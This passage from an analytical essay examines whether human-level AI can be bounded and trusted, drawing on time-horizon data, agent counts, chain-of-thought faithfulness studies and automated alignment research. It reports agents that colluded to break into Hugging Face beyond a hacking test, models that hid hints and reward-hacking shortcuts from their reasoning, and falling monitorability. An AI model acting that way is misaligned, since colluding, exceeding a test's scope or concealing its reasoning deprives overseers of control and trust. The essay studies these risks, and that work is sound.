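| 8 hours | 26% |

A model with a time horizon of about two hours would still complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person a full working day. It would also fail about one in 50 tasks that take a person a minute, a high rate for such short tasks.

These percentages are averages over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular dangerous eight-hour task therefore learns little from the 26% figure, because the model may be able to do that task every time.

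Models have also moved quickly through the range that matters for research assistance:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

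The first four values come from METR's January 2026 update, which used a larger set of tasks and raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. METR corrected an error in its method that March, so these values are slightly out of date. They are also imprecise, with a range for Opus 4.5 of under three hours to more than twelve. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what METR could measure, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

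Even with these errors, the best models went from tasks of about an hour to tasks longer than a working day in roughly a year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about nine months to get from an eight-hour day to a 40-hour week. A company that wanted to stop in between would have to test its models, agree on what the results meant and change its plans within that time.

However, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. They have clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically, and the people who attempt them are new to the problem, like recent hires. Naam compares the results with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours. He estimates that the equivalent on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible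 requests and faulty tools.

Naam uses this gap to argue that popular forecasts of AI progress are far too fast. He makes a good case that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can reliably do at work. But a model with a low 80% horizon can still succeed at a considerable share of long tasks, so a low horizon doesn't show that the model is safely below human level. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. A research assistant with that success rate would be unreliable, but the rate is far from zero, which matters if the goal is to keep a system from doing something at all.

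Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring other models' training, 35% when starting a training run, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's index of general ability. The best models gain about 14 points a year on the overall index, so if the two scores are comparable, Astra's mathematics is about five months ahead of its programming.

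The differences are larger outside programming and mathematics. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. METR found that horizons grew at similar rates in most of these domains but differed greatly in length, and it expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

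Work that depends on judgement seems to lag furthest behind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

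An AI system that programs better than it judges is awkward for a plan that stops at human level. If developers stop when its programming reaches that level, it will have too little judgement to lead research. Waiting for its judgement to reach human level would leave them with a system whose programming, and probably hacking, is far beyond it.

A developer might try to choose a better profile of abilities. Mateusz observes that people have a general factor of intelligence, so those who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, but that dyslexia and dyscalculia can impair one ability and leave the rest intact. He asks whether developers could deliberately create similar impairments in AI. A commenter on his post thought this would be hard with present understanding, which is close to Yudkowsky's view. The weaknesses of 2026 models are mostly in areas where training is difficult,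 not in areas developers chose, and companies are working hard to remove them.

### Thirty thousand agents

A reader of the questions to Conjecture asked whether an AI with human-level abilities is still within the human range if it writes long texts in seconds and works day and night. Conjecture's fraudster can tell only so many lies in a day. That limit comes from speed and numbers, so a system could reason exactly like a person and still exceed it thousands of times over.

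Large numbers of agents are already in use. In September 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents on one internal platform. If they all ran all week, they would log

30,000 × 168 = 5,040,000 hours.

A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, so this equals the hours of 126,000 employees.

It doesn't equal the output of 126,000 employees. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an hour of an agent's time can be worth several of a person's. But it can also be worth nothing, since agents at OpenAI fail at slightly more than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent may also spend much of its time waiting for an experiment to finish, and many agents may try the same idea. People also have to check the results, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

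Many short tasks are also not equivalent to one long task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A single task that takes 1,000 hours is more like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. So 30,000 agents that can each manage only a day's work won't necessarily manage a project that takes one person a year.

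METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a rough idea of the difference between hours worked and results. If progress there has about doubled, those agent hours, together with whatever else changed, have let the company do two years' work in one. That is a huge gain for a research company, but far less than the work of 126,000 added researchers.

The hours of AI work are growing quickly, though. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one agent working day. The number of these per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 a day, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). That is nearly two agents working around the clock for every researcher. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time.

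Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that human-level systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He estimated that whoever trained the first one would have enough computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are about one ten-thousandth of 300 million. But if the cost of running a fixed model falls fourfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the budget that pays for 30,000 agents today would pay for 300 million equally capable ones in less than seven years.

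Karnofsky's argument assumes that the copies could work together against people. The problems that make 30,000 agents in a company less productive would also hinder a hostile group, at least in part. The group would still need workable plans and ways to act in the physical world. But a population of that size would be much harder for people to supervise, and a small fraction could do a lot of damage while the rest behaved well.

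The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far about how groups of agents behave. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents at once and had intended each to work alone. The agents found ways to communicate, and many joined in attacking Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Testing one agent could not have revealed this behavior, because it would have had no others to contact. We can't predict from this one incident how a population of CoEms would behave, since the agents were far below human level in some respects and above it in others. But tests of a single copy can't establish a limit for the group. Developers would have to test groups of about the size they plan to use, in conditions where the agents could find each other.

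Speed and numbers are nevertheless the easiest parts of "human level" to control. A company can count how many copies its computers are running and for how long, which is far simpler than measuring judgement. It could slow each copy down, let only a few communicate, or require a person's approval before an agent starts more agents. These limits would all make the system less useful, and nobody knows how many copies would be safe. But an auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise to run at most 1,000 copies.

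### A limit that the owner can't remove

Mateusz also asks how stable a human-level limit would be, since a safe system might become dangerous through its own learning or because people modified it. Conjecture's leader, Connor Leahy, discussed the second possibility in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (April 2023). He expected that someone could easily make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent by changing some variables, and said that its safety case would then fail and people would die. He was aiming for a system that is safe when a responsible user follows the exact instructions.

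The claim that a CoEm is bounded is weaker if the system is safe only when used properly, even though the same is true of cars and most other technology. If the owner can raise the system's ability by editing a file, human level is only one of many possible settings. People would then be relying on the owner's restraint, which cognitive emulation was supposed to make less important.

In Conjecture's later design, a program built from small tactics has to specify which language model to call, how many copies to run, and when to wait for a person. Any of these variables might matter, and someone could change them in minutes. The program's readable structure, which helps developers find mistakes, would also make these settings easy for a reckless developer to find.

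Karnofsky's 2012 proposal for "Tool AI", which Mateusz discusses, has the same weakness. A tool works out which action would best achieve some aim and explains its answer to a person, who decides what to do. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought tools would be much safer, and noted that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software. This also means a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by adding one step. Mateusz thinks people would often want to, since agents are more useful in many jobs.

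A stronger bound would leave the dangerous ability out of the system. One of the stranger schemes Mateusz mentions is to train a scientific AI only on text translated into Sumerian, a language that died out thousands of years ago. A weaker AI would translate its answers into English, but only if they were about medicine. If the scientific AI escaped, it would have trouble manipulating anyone, and any new Sumerian on the internet would be extremely suspicious. Mateusz isn't sure the proposal is serious, but it shows how a scheme can restrain an AI much better than it restrains the AI's owner, who in this case could connect a translator that passes everything on.

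A limit on an AI system constrains the system's user only if the user can't change it or can't afford to. A company could keep the system on its own computers and let customers send requests without giving them access to the settings. This would stop most customers from changing the limit, but not the company itself or thieves who copied the system. Constraining the company would require someone outside it with the power to refuse changes and a way to detect any the company made anyway.

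The difficulty of undoing a limit is a reasonable measure of its strength. An approval step is easy to delete. If a coding assistant had never learned any psychology, as Conjecture hoped to arrange with its empty language models, its owner might have to spend months and a great deal of money teaching it. But owners will look for the easiest change, which may be to replace the assistant's language model with a stronger one that another company sells. As long as ordinary models keep improving, anyone who has a CoEm can probably make it more capable this way, so Conjecture's limit would be only as strong as the limits on everyone else's models.

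## Does reasoning like a human make a system as safe as a human?

Conjecture relies partly on limiting a system's ability, but it also wants its systems to be as safe as people, and for the same reasons. If that worked, human-like reasoning might offer some protection even where the limits on ability were weak.

Proposals such as cognitive emulation assume that developers can make an AI reason as people do, and that reasoning this way would make it as safe as a person. Researchers have tested how closely AI follows human thinking in chess, psychology experiments and simple arithmetic. There is much less evidence for or against the second assumption, so the debate about it depends mostly on argument.

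### Chess programs that imitate people

Chess websites keep records of billions of moves by players of known strength, which makes chess a good place to compare human and machine decisions. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their colleagues (2020) first tested whether a weakened program plays like a weaker person. They made 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, each searching to a different depth. They counted how often each version chose the move a person had played in about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands.

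Weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish imitated human players poorly. The strongest version best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players, although it plays far better than they do. A developer who holds back a superhuman system may therefore get one that performs at human level but makes quite different decisions from a human.

The researchers had more success with Maia, which uses the same type of neural network as AlphaZero but learns from human games instead of games against itself. Maia estimates which move a person would play, without searching through future moves. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each rating band, and each was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its own band.

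Later programs improved on this. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare several of them on the same 884,049 positions:

| Model | Human moves matched | Sees earlier positions or moves | Searches ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | No | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | Yes | No |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | Yes | Yes |
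| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes | No |

The average chess position has more than 30 legal moves, so matching 57% of human choices is impressive. No program could match them all, because equally strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

But these scores are weak evidence of how the programs reach their answers. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed to think like a chess player, matched more moves than Maia-2. Searching ahead raised Allie's score by only 0.2 percentage points. People look ahead, so the gain should have been larger if matching moves were a sensitive test of human reasoning. A network can also learn some planning without an explicit search, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind people's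 decisions.

Maia shares some human biases but not all of them. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which paired Maia with a stronger program, found that Maia favours captures and checks, as people do. People also tend to overlook good moves that go backwards, but Maia did not avoid these moves more than the stronger program did.

The programs are also less accurate at predicting people's worse moves. *Maia-2* (2024) suggests that this is because people try to avoid mistakes, which makes bad moves more random than good ones. This is a problem for Conjecture, which hopes that its systems will fail in familiar human ways. A program can get a good overall score mainly by predicting sensible moves, even if it predicts blunders much less accurately.

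A network's design also doesn't show whether it will imitate human players or surpass them. Monroe and colleagues used the same design for Maia-3, which can imitate a club player, and for Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that gained more than 100 rating points from adopting it and went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments.

### A model of many psychology experiments

The language model Centaur (unrelated to the chess paper) is a similar attempt to imitate people, across much of psychology. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each participant's next choice.

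Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did in almost every experiment. It still predicted choices well when a task's story changed, for example from spaceships to magic carpets. Its internal activity also predicted people's brain activity better than the original Llama's did, although Centaur was not trained on brain scans. The brain result is more relevant than the matching choices to whether Centaur reasons like a human, but two systems can contain information about the same things and use it differently.

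Critics who changed the tests found that Centaur behaved very differently from people. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) reports that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced a task's instructions with an order to always give one particular answer. A person would obey, but Centaur often kept predicting what participants in the original experiment had chosen, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the data without relying much on the instructions.

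The tests far from its training that Centaur fails are the right ones for Conjecture's purposes, though it may be unfair to reject Centaur as a psychological model for failing them. An AI that replaced a bank clerk would sometimes receive new instructions, and its employer would need it to follow them as a clerk would. The memory result also shows that an AI can learn to predict human choices without acquiring the limits that help produce those choices.

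### One sum, two methods

Simple arithmetic is a more direct example of how a system can reach the same answer as a person by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model. They built a more readable approximation of the network, used it to find the parts that seemed responsible for an answer, and then altered those parts in the original model to check whether they were.

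When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, roughly 92. The other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together, they gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. This method is correct, but it isn't the one they had found inside the network. The model had probably learned to add through practice during training, and had learned separately to explain addition from text in which people explain it.

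Any two reliable ways of adding give the same answers, so correct answers can't show which one a system uses. Mistakes are more informative, but they can also mislead. When the correct answer is 95, a child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A system that gets the last digit right but estimates the size slightly too low could also get 85, and a tester who saw only that answer might conclude that the system made human mistakes. But if the system's estimate were too high, it might give 105, which forgetting to carry would never produce.

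Two ways of reasoning can give the same answers on every test case and different answers elsewhere. More varied tests rule out more alternatives, but no test covers every future situation. To show that a system reasons like a human, developers need evidence about its internal computation as well as its answers. The Anthropic study shows that developers can sometimes get this evidence, but its methods gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even those accounts covered only part of what the network was doing.

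People can be wrong about their own reasoning too. Many adults who add 36 and 59 would find it hard to say exactly how they did it, and might also describe the textbook method. So an inaccurate explanation is human-like in a way, but this likeness doesn't help a supervisor.

### Does a written chain of thought show the real reasons?

A model's chain of thought might solve this problem if it reveals what influenced the model's answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

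Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In the rest, the models usually argued for the suggested answer as if the hint had played no part.

The researchers also trained models on tasks where an unintended shortcut earned a high score. The models learned to use the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed nearly all of the cheating in those tasks.

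These experiments may exaggerate how much a chain of thought leaves out on difficult tasks, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR found in 2025 that when a hint was complicated enough to need working out, the chain of thought almost always revealed that the model was using it. Planning serious sabotage would probably also take several steps, so a model might have to write down some of the plan, and its chain of thought could then be useful evidence of wrongdoing.

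OpenAI studies a more practical property, monitorability, which is how well a supervisor can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a paper from the company, found that watching the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. It found no large loss of monitorability from the amount of reinforcement learning that developers were then using.

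OpenAI has since said that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, its leading model of September 2026. Supervisors can still learn something from the model's reasoning, but they can't assume that monitoring that worked on one generation will work as well on the next. Conjecture also requires that nothing unexplained happens in the background, and a readable chain of thought doesn't show that.

### Familiar failures can still be terrible

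Suppose developers solve these problems and build a system that reasons like a person. Conjecture claims only that such a system would, when in doubt, fail in human-like ways instead of completely unpredictable ones. This is a reasonable advantage. A company can prepare for an employee who gets tired, misreads an instruction or exaggerates her results, because it has seen these failures before.

Commenting on Conjecture's proposal, Wei Dai objected that people often know about a danger and still can't prevent it. He wrote that nobody seems to know how to build a company or an economy whose most powerful leaders don't behave like film villains, and that even organisations devoted to AI safety join the race to build more capable systems. He also quoted Conjecture's complaint that other developers are racing, and asked how this fits with its claim that societies know how to build safe institutions.

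Someone replied that institutions do improve, since food and medicine are much safer than they were in Victorian times. That's true, but it took generations, and most people survived each failure and could learn from it. The improvement is better evidence that people can eventually control a familiar risk than that they can quickly control a new one.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai argues that human values may fail in unfamiliar situations, as machine learning systems do. Elsewhere he gives the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures who seem able to feel. Would it be all right to switch the game off, and would saving it first make any difference if nobody plans to run it again? Most people have no reliable instinct about this because nothing like it has ever happened to them. An AI that copied their moral reasoning would have the same trouble,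 and might meet many more such situations.

One reader replied to Dai that instinct protects people from the dangerous conclusions they can reach through reflection. Someone may convince himself that killing a whole class of people would benefit society, then hold back because his gut tells him it's wrong. Dai doubted that instincts would work far outside the situations that formed them, but he later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. Conjecture expects to leave most human emotions out of its systems. Such a system might follow the argument for mass murder as a person would, but without the revulsion that makes most people stop.

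Gaining power would also put a human-like system in an unfamiliar situation. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes a forum comment that human friendliness is largely a way of cooperating with people of similar power, and often fails when someone becomes much more powerful. If so, an accurate imitation of a friendly person would also become less friendly as its power grew, even if nobody tampered with it. This may be too cynical, since some people do use power well, but as with uploads, a person's good behaviour among equals doesn't show whether they would.

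### Safeguards outside the mind

People are also safe for reasons that have little to do with how they think. Their bodies, their circumstances and other people all restrict what they can do. An AI could copy human reasoning perfectly and still lack most of these restrictions:

| Safeguard | How it restrains people | What changes for an AI that reasons like a person |
|---|---|---|
| Slowness | Others have time to notice a bad plan and respond | The system may finish the plan first, unless developers slow it down |
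| Mortality | Even a dictator eventually dies | The program can run indefinitely, and someone can restore it from a backup |
| Dependence on others | Soldiers, officials and suppliers can refuse to help | Copies of the system may be able to do many of their jobs |
| Law | Courts can fine or imprison an offender | A court can punish the owner, but the program may have nothing to lose |

Developers could rebuild some of these safeguards by slowing the system down, deleting copies after a fixed time, or giving people control of something every copy needs, such as electricity. But these controls would be external, and they would work just as well on a system that reasoned nothing like a human.

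Dependence on others may be the most important safeguard on the list. No tyrant can guard every prison and collect every tax himself, so he needs many people to cooperate, and each of them can refuse. If copies of one AI did all this work, they might all refuse or all obey, so needing many copies would add little protection over needing one.

People fear death, so they resist anyone who tries to kill them, and most would also resist having their values changed by force. Too close a copy of human motives would therefore be a disadvantage for developers who want a corrigible AI, one that doesn't resist being shut down or having its values changed. Joe Carlsmith observes in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that humans are not corrigible in this sense but are not trying to kill everyone either.

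Developers therefore have to choose which human motives to keep. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point. It argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AI probably can too, and if they can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. But to be human-like enough, the AI would need good social motives, and nobody yet knows how to write code that would produce them. On this view, good motives matter more than a human reasoning style, and developers have to design them in.

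### A worker who can be reset

Supporters can answer that a digital worker allows safeguards that are impossible with a person. One of Conjecture's readers, who had studied neuroscience, pointed out that developers could read and edit every connection in such a system. They could also wipe its memory, restore it to an earlier state, and run it through the same situation many thousands of times with small changes. An employer can interview a human candidate only so many times, and the candidate remembers each interview.

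Resetting is especially useful for testing. To find out whether a system would take a bribe, developers can offer it a small one, reset it, offer a larger one, and so on until it accepts. With a person, each offer would affect her response to the next.

Even so, a system with a clean test record could still fail often when widely used. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 30,000 copies each making 100 similar decisions a day would make about 900 bad decisions a day. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not be true if the system can recognise a test.

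People can also read every connection in a model without understanding what the connections do. The researchers at Anthropic had complete access to their model and still needed special methods to find out how it added two numbers. Editing a model is similarly difficult, because removing one unwanted behavior may change others that nobody thought to test.

Another of Conjecture's readers went further and thought developers should aim for something better than a human mind from the beginning, because people are hard to understand, hard to persuade, easy to mislead and often unethical. One reply was that some people do well on all these counts, and developers could build systems like them. That would help, but safety would then depend on choosing the right qualities to copy, because human likeness alone would not be enough.

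### Safe without being human-like

If developers have to choose and test for good behaviour anyway, perhaps a safe AI doesn't need to resemble people at all. Carlsmith defends a version of this view in his 2025 essay, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think strange, inhuman drives would make a superintelligence catastrophic.

Carlsmith thinks the drives may well be strange, though perhaps less so than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Language models learn from human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. Later training can try to make honesty one of the model's goals, though a model that understands honesty won't necessarily be honest. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't directly give early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes.

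Carlsmith's main argument is that the kind of goal matters more than how human it is. If an AI has a long-term goal for the whole world and enough power to achieve it, a small error in that goal could be disastrous, because the AI would reshape everything to fit the error. Carlsmith would not try to build such a system even if its values seemed perfect, because it would still take control away from people.

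He would rather build AI that follows instructions and rejects certain actions. A person with a firm rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if she expects that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number she tells. An AI with a similar rule against resisting shutdown would accept shutdown now, even if it could then never follow another instruction.

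Such rules can tolerate some error. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but not in some strange cases. Two honest people, Bob and Sally, also have slightly different ideas of honesty, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation wouldn't automatically expect Bob to lie in it. The difference between honesty and schmonesty matters only if it leads to a catastrophe in a situation that the AI actually meets.

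Carlsmith compares this with a program that sorts photographs of cats. Such programs make mistakes that no person would make, yet they usually recognise a cat in a new kind of photograph. Asking for the most cat-like image possible is more demanding, because a search for extremes will find any flaw in how the program identifies cats. He thinks that rejecting a dangerous action is more like recognising a cat than like searching for the most cat-like image possible.

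The comparison is persuasive about ordinary mistakes, but less so about an AI that is actively looking for ways to achieve a goal, since a photograph doesn't look for a way past the classifier. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI with a goal and a rule against lying may find a harmful plan that involves no lies. OpenAI's agents did something like this when they broke into Hugging Face but kept to their rule against manipulating people. Making the rule stronger doesn't rule out such plans, and an AI that gave one rule absolute priority might become too cautious to do anything useful.

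Carlsmith's answer is to restrict the harmful options available to an AI rather than rely on its motives alone. A rule then has fewer cases to cover, and a failed attempt at harm has real consequences for the AI. He would also avoid increasing a system's abilities and its freedom at the same time. Developers could finish training it, test it thoroughly at that level of ability, and only then let it do riskier work. These precautions should be easier to apply to systems of intermediate ability than to a superintelligence, which might have too many ways around any restriction.

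He also asks critics to show that a slightly wrong rule against seizing power would usually fail catastrophically. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a slightly wrong goal could ruin the world if a superintelligence pursued it without limit, but they have not shown the same for such a rule. The request is fair, but the lack of such an argument doesn't show that the rules will hold. An AI that tried to seize power once in 10,000 opportunities would be intolerable, even though the same error rate would be excellent for a cat classifier.

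Human likeness would still be valuable on this view because it helps people predict what a system will do. If developers knew that an AI applied the idea of honesty exactly as Sally does, they could ask what Sally would do in a new situation. If its concept were a strange one that only resembled honesty, they would need many more tests and would still be less sure. Carlsmith therefore calls relying on powerful AI with alien motives "extremely scary", though he thinks it might work.

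Carlsmith hopes that early systems will help researchers find a way to build AI with motives that people can understand and control before anyone builds a superintelligence. Conjecture wants people to understand the systems before depending on them at all. That order is safer if there is time for it, because Carlsmith's requires people to trust research from systems they don't yet understand.

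## Can human-level systems produce alignment work that people can trust?

Like every plan to train a human-level AI as an alignment researcher, Carlsmith's hope depends on people being able to trust the research. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes Leike as wanting a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well".

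Trust in alignment work by human-level systems depends on whether the systems can do the work, whether people can tell good work from bad, and whether the systems would try. Each condition needs its own evidence, because a capable system might hold back and an honest one might make mistakes that nobody notices. There was very little such evidence until 2026.

### Fixing ten known faults

The most encouraging result so far comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen and colleagues used copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, seeking power, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

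Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, and train the smaller model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The agents shared their scores and code, so they could build on each other's methods.

For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these figures using the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on another, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. If a method failed to improve the model's score on just one test, its overall score was zero. The rules prohibited agents from using the test questions or copying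 a stronger model's answers, and disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a test hidden from the agents. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations designed to provoke it.

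Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who covered seven of the ten faults. They had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

However, the conditions favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the people could not revise an idea after submitting it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and the best of many imprecise measurements is usually partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the top method would look about five points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at leading AI companies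 might have had better ideas.

In another experiment, 30 new runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. So the agents didn't need an expert to guide them on these tasks, but they still relied on human research, because every run began with a review of published work. When the fault to fix was giving in to users, 98% of the agents' methods took the same approach, which built on a 2023 paper.

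The experiment closest to the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of its roughly 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples for this result, but it was working directly to improve the score on that audit, which covered only those ten faults.

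Anthropic announced a study called *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* in August 2026. The paper's title no longer includes "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which describes the evidence better because people had already named each fault, built tests for it, and checked that the tests worked. The choice of tests mattered a lot, since agents that worked on only one test found methods that didn't carry over to others.

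### Questions without a score

When results can be scored, an agent that tries 150 methods needs only a few good ideas, because the scores show which methods work. Without a score, someone has to read all 150 proposals and decide which are right.

For example, suppose agents find a training method that stops today's models from deceiving people. Someone then has to decide whether it will still work on a much more capable model. They can test it on a range of existing models and plot the results, but the model they care about doesn't exist yet. That model may recognise tests that earlier models mistook for real use, or find ways to mislead people that the training never covered. Researchers might disagree about whether the trend will continue, and no score from existing models would settle it. They could build the stronger model and find out, but if the method failed, they would have a deceptive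 model that was good at hiding its deception.

Anthropic ran into a mild form of this problem in its April experiment with nine copies of Claude. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap between a weak model and a stronger one in seven days. The nine copies recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But these were small models, and when Anthropic tried the winning method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic could run this test safely because Sonnet 4 already existed and was not dangerous.

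Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many tasks like this.

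Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates conceptual from experimental work slightly differently. He expects AI to become good at designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to measure. But he counts designing the measurements as conceptual work, even though it is often the hardest part of an experimental project. By his definition, people did the conceptual work in Chen and colleagues' study before the agents started.

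### Two papers that failed

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle questions without a score, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the characters, or "personas", that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect that a model's input data has changed since its training. The agents could not look up the answers, and the people who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work.

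Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and time on specialised chips for its experiments. The graders scored one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 out of 6 ("strong reject").

The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty equipment settings. Their first ideas were sensible and resembled the human researchers' own early approaches. But when an idea failed a small test, they dropped it and moved on to something less interesting. The agent studying personas had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which one of its graders called "a huge leap".

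The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review program rejected every draft it received. Both agents had more than half their model budget left, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

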